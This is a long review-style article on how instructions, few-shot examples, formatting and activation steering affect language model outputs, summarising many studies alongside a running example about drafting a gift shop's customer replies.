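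Anthropic's general advice also begins with writing clear, direct instructions. It compares Claude to a brilliant new employee who doesn't know how the office works, and suggests showing the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, because a prompt that would confuse the colleague will confuse Claude too. Wording matters even when the intention seems obvious. Claude may only suggest changes if asked "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?", but it will make them if told "Change this function to improve its performance."

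All of this advice comes from companies writing about their own products, and apart from the GPT-5.6 figures, they seldom publish data to support it. They see far more prompts than any outside researcher, so their advice deserves some weight. But developers can't tell from it how large an effect to expect, or whether anyone compared the recommended prompt with a good set of examples.

### What the guides keep from the other view

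The companies still recommend using the rest of the context. Anthropic calls examples "one of the most reliable ways to steer" the format, tone and structure of Claude's output, which are most of what the shop owner wants. It also recommends giving reasons. Claude follows a ban on ellipses better if the prompt explains that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud. The explanation describes the situation rather than giving an order, and Claude can generalise from it to preferences that nobody listed.

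OpenAI's suggested template for GPT-5.5 opens with one or two sentences defining the model's role. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* notes that prompt writers had been arguing about whether such definitions still had any effect. Anthropic thinks even a one-sentence role makes a difference. A role is a kind of opening frame, although it is usually written as an instruction.

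For GPT-5.6, OpenAI advises keeping examples that express a product requirement or fix a measured problem. For visual design with GPT-6.2, it recommends a reference image because an image can supply details that are hard to put into words. The same argument seems to apply to prose. Jo from the gift shop could probably recognise her voice in a letter much more easily than write rules for it.

Explicit instructions have replaced other steering methods for some tasks. When Anthropic withdrew prefill from newer models, it said that better instruction following had made most uses of prefill unnecessary. Developers who once started a reply with "Here is the requested summary" to keep the model from writing an introduction can now ask it to leave the introduction out.

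### Do examples still help reasoning models?

If clear instructions already give a model most of what it needs, adding examples should improve its answers only slightly. Researchers have tested this mainly on reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning at length before answering, and on mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" R1's performance. It recommended describing the problem and the output format directly, with no examples. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for models such as o3 and o4-mini, is milder, advising users to try without examples first and add a few if the requirements are complex.

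In June 2025, Cheng, Pan and colleagues found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that part of the apparent benefit of examples came from a marking error. Their prompts told models to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. Common testing software marked the last number in the reply, even if it wasn't the one in the box, so a correct answer could be marked wrong. Examples showed models how to end their answers in a form the software could read, and the resulting higher scores looked like better reasoning.

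After Cheng and colleagues corrected the marking, eight worked examples generally did no better than the instruction alone on two sets of mathematics problems, whichever of seven methods they used to choose the examples. When they replaced half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX", Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model in that test, did about as well as before, and sometimes slightly better. They concluded that strong models mostly ignore the examples and follow the instruction. Older or weaker models, such as LLaMA2-7B from 2023, still gained from the examples.

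This is some of the best support for the instruction view, but the evidence view can explain it too. A model that usually solves such problems is already past the crossover point. The tests used ordinary instruction-trained models rather than reasoning models, so they can't explain why R1 got worse.

*From Harm to Help* (2025) used high-quality worked solutions by R1 as examples and found that adding more of them consistently lowered accuracy. When an example closely resembled the new problem, models treated the two as the same and copied intermediate steps word for word, so the example was clearly influencing them. GPT-3 had made a similar mistake with a single translated sentence. When the problems differed, models had trouble drawing a useful strategy from the example.

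The remedy in *From Harm to Help* is to turn the examples into explicit insights before the model solves the problem. On the 2025 AIME, this raised GPT-4.1's score by 14.0 per cent and o1-mini's by 2.7 per cent. So the examples contained useful information, but at least some models used it better when it was stated as advice.

Later tests have found more harm from examples. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in altered versions of the real world, few-shot prompts lowered accuracy for nearly all models. An updated R1 fell from a perfect score to between 88 and 98 per cent, depending on the altered world's rules. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which isn't a reasoning model, fell from 89 to 67 per cent under one set of rules. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) finds that even correct examples can make a model perform worse than no examples would if their inputs don't match the real ones.

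Some evidence points the other way. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) tested smaller models trained on R1's outputs, with zero to five worked examples. Three of them, including the smallest and a 32-billion-parameter model, scored best on the 2024 AIME with one example. Adding more rarely helped and often lowered scores. The paper reports very large improvements over a direct prompt, but these combine the effects of the example and of prompting for step-by-step reasoning. AIME has only thirty problems a year, so one extra correct answer raises a score by more than three percentage points.

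The most helpful result for the shop owner comes from *DeepSEA* (2026), an October benchmark for Southeast Asian languages. Three examples made models notably worse at mathematics and science but made most of them significantly better at answering questions and summarising. The paper suggests the mathematics and science examples did harm because they contained only final answers, which led models to skip their working. For the other tasks, the examples showed what a good answer looks like.

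This explanation would also account for much of the disagreement between the studies. Examples influence the form of the reply, which helps if the model would otherwise miss the form the writer wants, and hurts if they lead it to a worse form than it would have produced without them. R1 is trained to solve mathematics problems with a long, effective chain of reasoning, which a few examples can easily disrupt. A letter to a disappointed customer is more like a summary, because there are many acceptable ways to write it and only some of them sound like Jo. But none of these tests measured tone, and many of the models named in the studies date from 2024 or early 2025.

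### When the instruction asks for an unusual answer

Models try to solve problems correctly even when they aren't told to, so Farajidizaji and Raina tested whether models follow instructions by asking for answers they wouldn't normally give. Their July 2026 study used five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each model had to choose an incorrect option in a multiple-choice test, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or give twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. The researchers used three datasets for each task and three wordings for each instruction.

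A model that can't solve a problem might give an unusual answer by accident. Farajidizaji and Raina therefore counted only the questions that a model got right under the ordinary instruction:

failure rate = (questions with the usual answer under both instructions) / (questions with the usual answer under the ordinary instruction).

The usual answer here is the correct one. A rate of 100 per cent means the model never carried out the unusual instruction on questions it could answer. The table gives the average over the three wordings for four of the nine datasets.

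| Model size | Reading test | Film reviews | Financial news | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 96% | 94% | 98% | 61% |
| 2B | 98% | 84% | 94% | 22% |
| 4B | 81% | 37% | 33% | 20% |
| 9B | 25% | 50% | 57% | 5% |
| 27B | 4% | 9% | 2% | 18% |

The smallest model could do the financial task, classifying 93 per cent of the sentences correctly, but it kept doing so when the prompt instructed it to do the opposite. A developer who measured only accuracy would miss this problem. The arithmetic figure for this model means less, because the model solved only about 9 per cent of those problems in the first place.

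Larger models mostly follow the unusual instruction, but not always. The 27B model followed it in nearly all of the reading and financial questions. On MultiArith, it solved 97 per cent of the problems under the ordinary instruction, but when told to give twice the answer, it gave the original answer 18 per cent of the time, more often than the 9B model did. Farajidizaji and Raina also cite Murthy and colleagues, who found in 2025 that even large instruction-tuned models can fail to follow simple instructions to modify an answer, and Fu and colleagues, who found that models with better mathematical reasoning don't necessarily follow instructions better.

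The study tested one family of models, none of them close in size to the flagship models of late 2026, with step-by-step thinking switched off. To choose a wrong option deliberately, a model had to identify the right one and avoid it without writing anything down. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 always has thinking switched on, and GPT-6 Astra has no setting that removes reasoning entirely, so both would probably do better. A request for a warm letter also conflicts much less with a model's training than a request for a wrong answer does.

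The results undermine the strongest version of the instruction view, in which a clear request is enough for any post-trained model, because a trained habit can outweigh a plain instruction in small models. But they don't show that examples would work better, since Farajidizaji and Raina didn't try any. Bigelow and colleagues' models needed many examples to adopt rotated sentiment labels on financial news, while Qwen3.5-27B nearly always reversed its labels after one instruction. The two studies used different models and label changes, but the comparison suggests that one sentence can replace a long list of examples in a sufficiently capable model.

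In the middle of the size range, the wording of the instruction mattered a great deal. When told in three different wordings to give the opposite sentiment for financial news, the 9B model failed 57 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points. Its accuracy under the three ordinary instructions varied by only about one point. A developer who tried just one of the unusual instructions could have concluded that the model almost always obeys or that it hardly ever does.

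## The view that steering through context is shallow and hard to predict

Sceptics think prompting in general is as unpredictable as Qwen3.5-9B's response to three wordings of one instruction. They doubt anyone can predict which changes to a context will matter, and distrust the explanations people give afterwards. If the shop owner's new prompt produced a kinder letter, the cause might be the frame about Jo, the sample replies or a stray line break, and the same prompt might do nothing for the next complaint.

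Results about punctuation made the sceptics' view hard to dismiss. Some of their other evidence concerns things any writer would expect to matter, such as examples and style. Correct examples can lower accuracy, and models can imitate one person's style poorly.

### Changing nothing but the layout

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much accuracy depends on parts of a prompt that carry no meaning. A few-shot prompt usually has labelled fields, such as "Passage:" and "Answer:". The researchers wrote rules for varying the separator after each label, the spaces or line breaks between fields, the capitalisation of the labels and the numbering of any options. For each task they kept the instruction, the examples and the order of the examples the same, drew ten formats at random and calculated the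 spread:

spread = accuracy under the best format − accuracy under the worst format.

Across 53 tasks and several models, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B. In one task, the model had to identify which of four kinds of stereotype a passage involved, so random guessing would have scored 25 per cent. The model was right 4 per cent of the time with the labels "passage:" and "answer:", and 83 per cent of the time without the two colons.

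The median spread is a fairer guide than the maximum. Spread is the gap between the best and worst formats, so it can only grow as researchers try more of them, and a developer who picks one sensible layout will usually land somewhere in between. Still, the effect was common, and larger models, more examples and instruction tuning didn't remove it. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points over 320 formats, with a maximum of 56. Two years later, *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reported that changing only the separator between few-shot examples could shift accuracy by 30 points.

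Formatting effects make it hard to attribute a result to a prompt's wording. If a developer adds a sentence about the model's role, on its own line with a colon, and accuracy rises by five points, the change in layout may account for the whole gain. When Sclar and colleagues made single changes to a format, such as a different space or separator, 24 per cent of the changes moved accuracy by at least five points under strict marking, and 11 per cent did under a more lenient method. To check whether the new sentence helped, the developer would have to test both versions of the prompt in the same set of layouts and see whether the new one scores higher in most of them.

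A developer also cannot easily improve a prompt's format by small steps. When Sclar and colleagues made two single changes in a row to a format, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, which is what shuffling the three scores at random would give. A format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another, and the choice of format could change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, there was a 14 per cent chance that it would trail by at least two under a different one.

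People who hold the evidence view can reply that layout is evidence too, as it was in Reynolds and McDonell's translation test. But even in that test, the plain layout beat ten examples on only one of the two versions of GPT-3. Nobody has a theory of text that predicts on which tasks two colons will ruin a model's performance.

### The same question a hundred times

In the Wharton School's *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each model every question 100 times under each prompt to separate the prompt's effect from random variation in the answers.

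The standard prompt told the model to give its answer in a set form. A second version left that instruction out, and two others began "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question". To pass a question, a model had to answer it correctly every time, at least 90 times or at least 51 times, depending on the threshold. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o passed about 47 per cent of the questions at the loosest threshold and about 30 per cent at the strictest. Guessing would give 25 per cent on a single attempt.

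Changing "Please" to "I order" in a prompt could greatly change the results on a single question. GPT-4o's scores differed by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. The researchers didn't correct for comparing so many questions, but chance can't plausibly explain gaps that large with 100 answers on each side. Over all 198 questions, the gains and losses almost cancelled. Only one of the six overall comparisons between the two phrasings was significant. In that comparison, GPT-4o mini passed 6.6 per cent more of the questions at the loosest standard when the prompt said "Please".

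The instruction on answer format had a more lasting effect, but only by the stricter standards. Removing it lowered the share of questions that GPT-4o got right all 100 times by 8.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o mini's share by 12.1. Neither model showed a clear difference at the 51-answer standard. The instruction seems to have made the answers more consistent without changing the model's usual answer, although free-form answers may also have been harder to mark.

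Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam, offers a way to measure this cancelling. It compares the gap between the best and worst prompt templates over a whole dataset with the average gap on individual examples:

interaction fraction = 1 − (gap over the dataset / average gap on single examples).

If the gift shop has two prompts for ten complaints, and each prompt works on a different five, their averages are identical, but the choice of prompt determines whether each letter works. The fraction is then 1. If one prompt works on all ten and the other on none, the fraction is 0, and the owner can use the better prompt for every complaint.

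For four small models that Sadrieh had trained further, the fraction averaged 54 per cent, so comparing average scores missed more than half of the sensitivity. The fraction exceeded 70 per cent on two language-understanding tests and was only 15 per cent on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly everything. In the Qwen family, it fell with size, from 66 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 41 per cent at 8 billion. Some of the sensitivity that average scores miss probably comes from examples on which the model finds two answers almost equally likely, since any change of wording could change which one it gives.

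Politeness may therefore greatly affect the letter about the birthday present even if it makes no overall difference across 198 questions. The shop owner also cannot generalise from that letter, since the prompt that suits it may be wrong for a letter about a cracked mug.

### How much of it comes from the marking

The main reply to the sceptics is that the effects researchers measured often came from their own marking software, as happened in the mathematics tests that Cheng and colleagues corrected. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) make a much broader argument. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates for each, and marked most of the answers twice.

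Automatic marking usually either searches the reply for an expected string or compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options. The string search misses correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. Comparing probabilities can mislead if the model was about to begin "The correct choice is", because the letters A to D may then all have tiny probabilities and the order among them may mean little. Hua and colleagues instead had another language model read the whole reply and decide whether it matched the correct answer.

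On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates under the usual marking, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judged the answers, accuracy averaged 90 per cent with a standard deviation of half a point. Rankings of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark whose marking software recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods agreed, and results varied little between templates under either.

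This is strong evidence against the largest numbers in the earlier literature, but it settles less about individual questions. Hua and colleagues also had people mark one model's answers to samples of 50 questions from each benchmark, under all twelve templates. On 73 per cent of the questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect. The template therefore changed the result on more than a quarter of the questions, and on nearly half of those in the hardest science set, although the researchers present the 73 per cent as a sign of stability. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling doesn't explain these changes. The swings on single questions that the Wharton team found therefore look real, although marking may account for much of the large swings in average accuracy that Sclar reported.

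### Tests on newer models

Most of this work used small or old models. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which both date from 2025 and are weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. The researchers altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

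| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Stray characters hurt the two commercial models less than they hurt Llama-3.1-8B, but damaged words still lowered every model's score by several points. Rewording a question barely affected most models, though it did lower GPT-5's score. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases may have been easy to read because a language model wrote them. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its scores may fall less in normal use. But when Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning, its average loss from three kinds of word-level damage fell only from 2.8 to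 2.4 points.

The researchers also divided the variation in each model's results into two parts. If *p* is the share of versions of a question that the model answers correctly, then

total variance = variance of *p* between questions + average of *p*(1 − *p*).

Two models can both score 75 per cent for different reasons. One gets the same three-quarters of the questions right however they are phrased, so all of its variance comes from the difficulty of the questions. The other gets every question right in three versions out of four, so all of its variance comes from the prompt. In the real results, the prompt accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds because they ran each version only once, so the figures include ordinary randomness as well as sensitivity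 to the prompt.

Choice of words can matter more than sentence structure. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* and found that replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by an average of 7.7 points, while rearranging the sentences lowered it by 1.6. But they also replaced words in the answer options. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", which is no longer the name of the theory, so a well-read person might hesitate too. On medical questions with free-form answers, 19 of the 23 models lost less than two points out of 50.

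These tests all measure accuracy, but a prompt writer who wants a certain tone or stance needs to know whether a prompt still has that effect when it is reworded. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) comes closer to testing this. In it, models chose which of two things they would deal with first, such as an unframed watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. Paraphrasing 262 of these questions produced no statistically reliable shift in the choices of the four models tested. This result is also an average, so choices on particular questions may still have changed in both directions.

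*Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) reports more mixed results. It examines how positive or negative material in the context affects a model's later decisions, even when the model only reads it. On average, negative material made models more cautious and positive material made them less so in all six prompt formats. The steering effect is therefore real, but its strength depended on the format. When the instruction to reply with only the answer was moved out of the question and into a system or developer message, the shift towards caution fell by about 7.5 percentage points in the open models. For Gemma, the average response to negative material even changed direction between some formats.

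### Prompts compared with changes to activations

Two studies from early 2026 compare prompting with activation steering, which may be a better way to control a model if prompts are so unreliable. Neither study gives much support to the idea that prompting is weaker.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, introduced SteerEval, a benchmark that covers the domains of personality, sentiment and language features, with targets at three levels of detail. A sentiment target might be to express enthusiasm, to do so with celebratory emphasis or, at the finest level, to include the word "hooray". Each combination of domain and level has eight targets, and each target has 30 test questions. GPT-4.1 mini scored each reply from 0 to 4 on how well it expressed the target, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The researchers combined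 the three scores using a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one of them is low.

The table shows this combined score for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three domains. DiffMean steers along the difference between the model's average activations for text that fits the target and text that doesn't. RePS trains a steering direction on pairs of such texts.

| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
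|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

The two activation methods matched prompting for broad targets but fell behind as the target became more specific, and DiffMean almost never produced the exact wording. This is probably because a prompt can contain the word "hooray", while a single direction in the activations is an imprecise way to specify one word. Increasing the strength helped only up to a point, after which the replies became less fluent and less responsive to the question.

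Some results support the sceptical view. On the most fine-grained sentiment tasks, Gemma scored only 2.57 out of 4 for expressing the target when prompted without examples, so it often failed in a way any reader could see. The value of examples also depended on the model: on average across all results, three examples raised the combined score by 0.02 for Gemma, 0.34 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.45 for Llama-3.1-8B. When Xu and colleagues used up to sixteen examples, broad targets gained little after the first few, and the most specific ones sometimes did worse. All three models date from 2024, so the exact scores matter less than the comparison between methods.

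Style requests might also interfere with the model's other tasks. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 requests, including humorous, formal, empathetic and misleading styles, on 171 exam questions from MMLU. The models had to reason in writing before answering. Some runs put the style request in the prompt, and others used Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a written request into changes to the model's activations. GPT-4o mini rated style and coherence on five-point scales.

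| Model and method | Style | Coherence | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

Asking for a style in the prompt did not reduce accuracy, but it hardly changed the style. Auto Steer changed the style more, but accuracy was 20 points lower than with prompting on the smaller model and 13.5 points lower on the larger one. When it steered the smaller model towards an educational style, accuracy fell to 25 per cent. Sprejer and colleagues used only the tool's default strength, and a lower strength might have reduced accuracy less. Using both methods together gave the smaller model its highest style score,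 3.86, but accuracy was still only 53 per cent.

The formal, analytical style of exam answers can explain only part of prompting's tiny effect. Requests for those styles had little room to raise scores. The judge rated answers about 4.9 out of 5 for "professional" even without a request. But scores for the humorous and empathetic styles started near the bottom of the scale and had plenty of room to rise.

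Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. In SteerEval, a prompt without examples raised its average score for expressing the target by about 2.1 points. On the exam questions, a style request raised its score by 0.2. Both scales span four points. The targets, prompts and judges differed, so the ratio isn't exact, but a tenfold difference is still large. SteerEval's questions were open-ended and written to give the target a chance to appear, while a multiple-choice question about algebra offers little opportunity to express empathy.

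### Measuring a prompt where it will be used

The sceptics' evidence shows that a result on one model or task is a poor guide to the next. Nobody could have predicted from SteerEval that a style request would have almost no effect on exam questions. But the evidence doesn't show that steering through context is weak. A layout effect of seven or eight points can't explain a rise from 30 warm replies in 100 to 80, and even the reports of sensitivity include steering effects that keep the same average direction across formats.

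For the gift shop, this changes how to spend 100 test replies. If the owner uses all of them on the late parcel, she learns a lot about that complaint and little about the rest of her post. Suppose her prompt produces a warm reply half the time on average, but its success rate varies between complaints with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard error of her estimate for complaints in general is

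√(0.20²/*k* + 0.21/*n*),

where *k* is the number of different complaints and *n* is the total number of replies. The 0.21 is the remaining variation between replies to the same complaint. With 100 replies to one complaint, the error is about 21 percentage points. With five replies to each of twenty complaints, it is about 6, for the same cost.

She should test the old and new prompts on the same twenty complaints, with each prompt in two or three layouts. If the new prompt does better in all of them, the improvement is probably due to its wording. She will have to repeat the test when she changes models, because the best layout and the value of her examples are both likely to change.

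## What examples in the prompt teach the model

Three sample replies could improve the gift shop's letters in two ways. They might teach the model a rule it didn't have, such as how Jo answers a complaint, or they might only show which kind of letter the owner wants, out of the many the model can already write. The difference affects how the owner should choose the examples. If they teach a rule, each one has to be right, and adding more should help. If they only point to something the model already knows, a few are enough, and one wrong answer may hardly matter. Researchers have found good evidence for both, mostly by giving models examples that contain errors.

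### Examples as pointers

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the examples in its prompt or has already learned it during pre-training, and thought the answer might vary by task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during pre-training, but it seemed more likely to learn other tasks, such as unscrambling words, from the prompt.

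One result from Brown and colleagues is a clear case of pointing. In the LAMBADA test, a model predicts the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage showed that only one word was missing, so GPT-3 gave some of its probability to longer continuations that also made sense. Brown and colleagues then added fill-in-the-blank examples with one-word answers. Accuracy was 76.2 per cent with no examples, 72.5 per cent with one and 86.4 per cent with several. They suggest that one example wasn't enough for the model to recognise the pattern. The examples showed the form of the answer but contained nothing about the test passages.

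Form may also explain a larger gain on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions. GPT-3 answered 14.4 per cent correctly with no examples and 41.5 per cent with several, though the answer to one question rarely helps with another. On TriviaQA, another question set, examples raised the score only from 64.3 to 71.2 per cent. Brown and colleagues suspect that the model was unfamiliar with the questions in WebQuestions or the style of their answers.

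In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models prompts with sixteen examples and replaced each correct label with one drawn at random, so that a glowing film review was as likely to be labelled "negative" as "positive". They tested six models, the largest of them GPT-3, on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Scores fell by an average of only 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, the examples usually kept most of their benefit. The main exception was GPT-J, which lost nearly 10 per cent in classification.

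Other changes lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with random sentences from an unrelated source, most of the models they tested lost between 3 and 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text in the usual way. The examples evidently helped by showing what kind of text to expect, which labels were available and how texts and labels were laid out together. Scores also improved little after the first eight examples.

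This surprised people who had assumed that models learned from the match between each input and its answer. But random labels are a weak test of whether a model can learn a rule, because they follow no rule that could replace what the model already knows, such as how to tell a good review from a bad one.

### Reversed labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues gave models a different rule to follow by reversing every label in the examples, so that good reviews were "negative" and bad ones "positive". Each prompt had sixteen examples of each class. The researchers marked the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would score well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

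OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3 per cent over six tasks when the examples had correct labels and 22.5 per cent when the labels were reversed. Reversing every answer would have given a score of 9.7 per cent, so the model followed the reversed labels most of the time. Smaller models hardly changed their answers. The GPT-3 models, including the largest, fell only to about 50 per cent. The largest GPT-3 model was also the largest that Min and colleagues tested, so their result depended partly on the models of the time.

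Wei and colleagues also tried labels with no relevant meaning, replacing "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar". The model then has to learn from the examples which label goes with which kind of text. Large models did this with little loss of accuracy. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM scored no better than chance with 8 or 62 billion parameters but well above it with 540 billion.

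Training on instructions made PaLM better at using "foo" and "bar", with a gain of 9.6 points for the smallest version, but worse at following reversed labels. The original PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31 per cent, while the instruction-trained versions never fell below chance. The training seems to have strengthened the ordinary meanings of the labels more than it improved learning from examples. It can't always have this effect, though, because text-davinci-002 was also trained on instructions.

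Models that can learn a reversed rule still learn it less well than the ordinary one. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels, even at the largest number of examples tested.

The evidence view explains these results fairly well. Random labels don't support any alternative rule, while reversed labels all support the same unlikely one, and a capable model can switch to it after enough examples. It would have been harder to predict from this view that GPT-3 would stop at 50 per cent. The simple version of the pointing theory, in which examples only ever select a task the model already knows, has to be loosened somewhat to explain the results with "foo" and "bar".

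### Hundreds of examples

GPT-3's context held 2,048 tokens, typically enough for 10 to 100 examples. By 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o could take 128,000 tokens and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro up to a million, so researchers could test prompts with many more examples, an approach called many-shot learning.

*Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on ten datasets. On nine of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro's performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples, so doubling the examples from 250 to 500 helped about as much as doubling them from 5 to 10. GPT-4o also improved on most of the datasets, but less steadily.

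Min and colleagues found almost no gain after eight examples. They suggested that a model can pick up the format and the set of labels from a handful of examples, and that a longer list mainly helps it learn how inputs relate to answers. If they were right, Gemini's continued improvement suggests that it was learning that relation. Bigelow and colleagues' persona tests, with up to 128 examples, are better evidence that a long list can override a habit from training, which Gemini's improvement doesn't show.

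Jo answers every letter herself, so the shop may have hundreds of old replies to use as examples. A few would probably be enough to show the length and layout she likes. The rest would be more useful for showing decisions that depend on the complaint, such as whether to offer a refund.

### When correct examples do harm

Wrong labels in the examples can leave accuracy almost unchanged. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, published in May 2026, tests whether correctly labeled examples can lower it, by changing the example inputs and giving each one the right answer for its new wording.

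In the main experiment, models classified sentences as positive or negative after seeing 32 examples. The researchers edited some of the example sentences to reverse their meaning and updated the labels to match. For instance, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" is positive, and the same sentence with "can't" is negative. The researchers did not edit the test sentences. This table shows the percentage of test sentences each model classified correctly, averaged over 100 random runs.

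| Model | No examples | 32 ordinary examples | 32 edited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 83.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Llama-2-7B would have done far better with no examples. The paper attributes this to the long run of negated sentences, which makes reversal look like part of the task and leads the model to reverse its answers for ordinary sentences too. As a check, the researchers replaced the example sentences with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" and kept the sentiment labels. Llama-2-7B still scored 85.6 per cent, and the newer models were almost unaffected. Irrelevant examples therefore did less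 harm than correct ones that followed a misleading pattern.

The effect also worked in the other direction. When the test sentences were the edited ones, Qwen3.5-9B classified 84.5 per cent correctly with no examples, 46.1 per cent with 32 ordinary examples and 93.9 per cent with 32 edited ones. There was nothing wrong with the ordinary examples, but they nearly halved its accuracy, possibly because the edited sentences look so much like the ordinary ones that the model gave them the same labels. The two smallest models in the newer families, however, did even worse with edited examples, which matched the test, than with ordinary ones.

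These results are hard to reconcile with the instruction view, because every example and test sentence came with the instruction "You are doing sentiment analysis. Only output positive or negative." This clear, repeated instruction didn't prevent the damage in the smaller models. The largest recent models showed little damage, but the test was so easy for them that it could have missed a modest loss.

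Irrelevant material in worked examples can lower accuracy on harder tasks. For logic puzzles, the researchers added distracting facts to eight worked examples and shuffled the premises, without changing the reasoning or answers. On the hardest puzzles, accuracy fell from 57.8 to 51.9 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 74.5 to 67.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B, but only from 87.1 to 86.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B. Most models still did better with the cluttered examples than with none. In mathematics, irrelevant numbers in sixteen examples cut Llama-2-7B's score on complex problems from 50.5 to 28.2 per cent. The 13B and 70B versions didn't lose accuracy on those problems, but the 70B version lost about six points on simple ones.

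Mixing edited and unedited examples is much safer. Llama-2-7B still scored 95.0 per cent with half of the 32 sentiment examples edited, and 80.3 per cent with three-quarters edited. The shop owner is more likely to go wrong by picking a lopsided set than by picking incorrect replies. She might choose Jo's answers to the angriest customers because they are the best written. Each answer would suit the letter it replied to, but the model could then write a grovelling apology to a customer with a mild question.

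### What a consistent set teaches by accident

When all the examples in a prompt put the answer in the same place, use the same set of labels, and have a similar length and register, the model is less likely to produce a reply that differs in any of those ways. Anything else the examples share can also affect the reply, even if the writer didn't notice or intend it.

Google's developer guide *Include few-shot examples* shows a model copying more from an example than the example was meant to show. The prompt asks for a phone's specifications in JSON, a structured data format, and includes one example to show that field names should be in lower case. Gemini's reply uses lower case, but it also includes a "product" field because the example had one. The reply without the example had no such field. The addition is harmless here and perhaps even useful.

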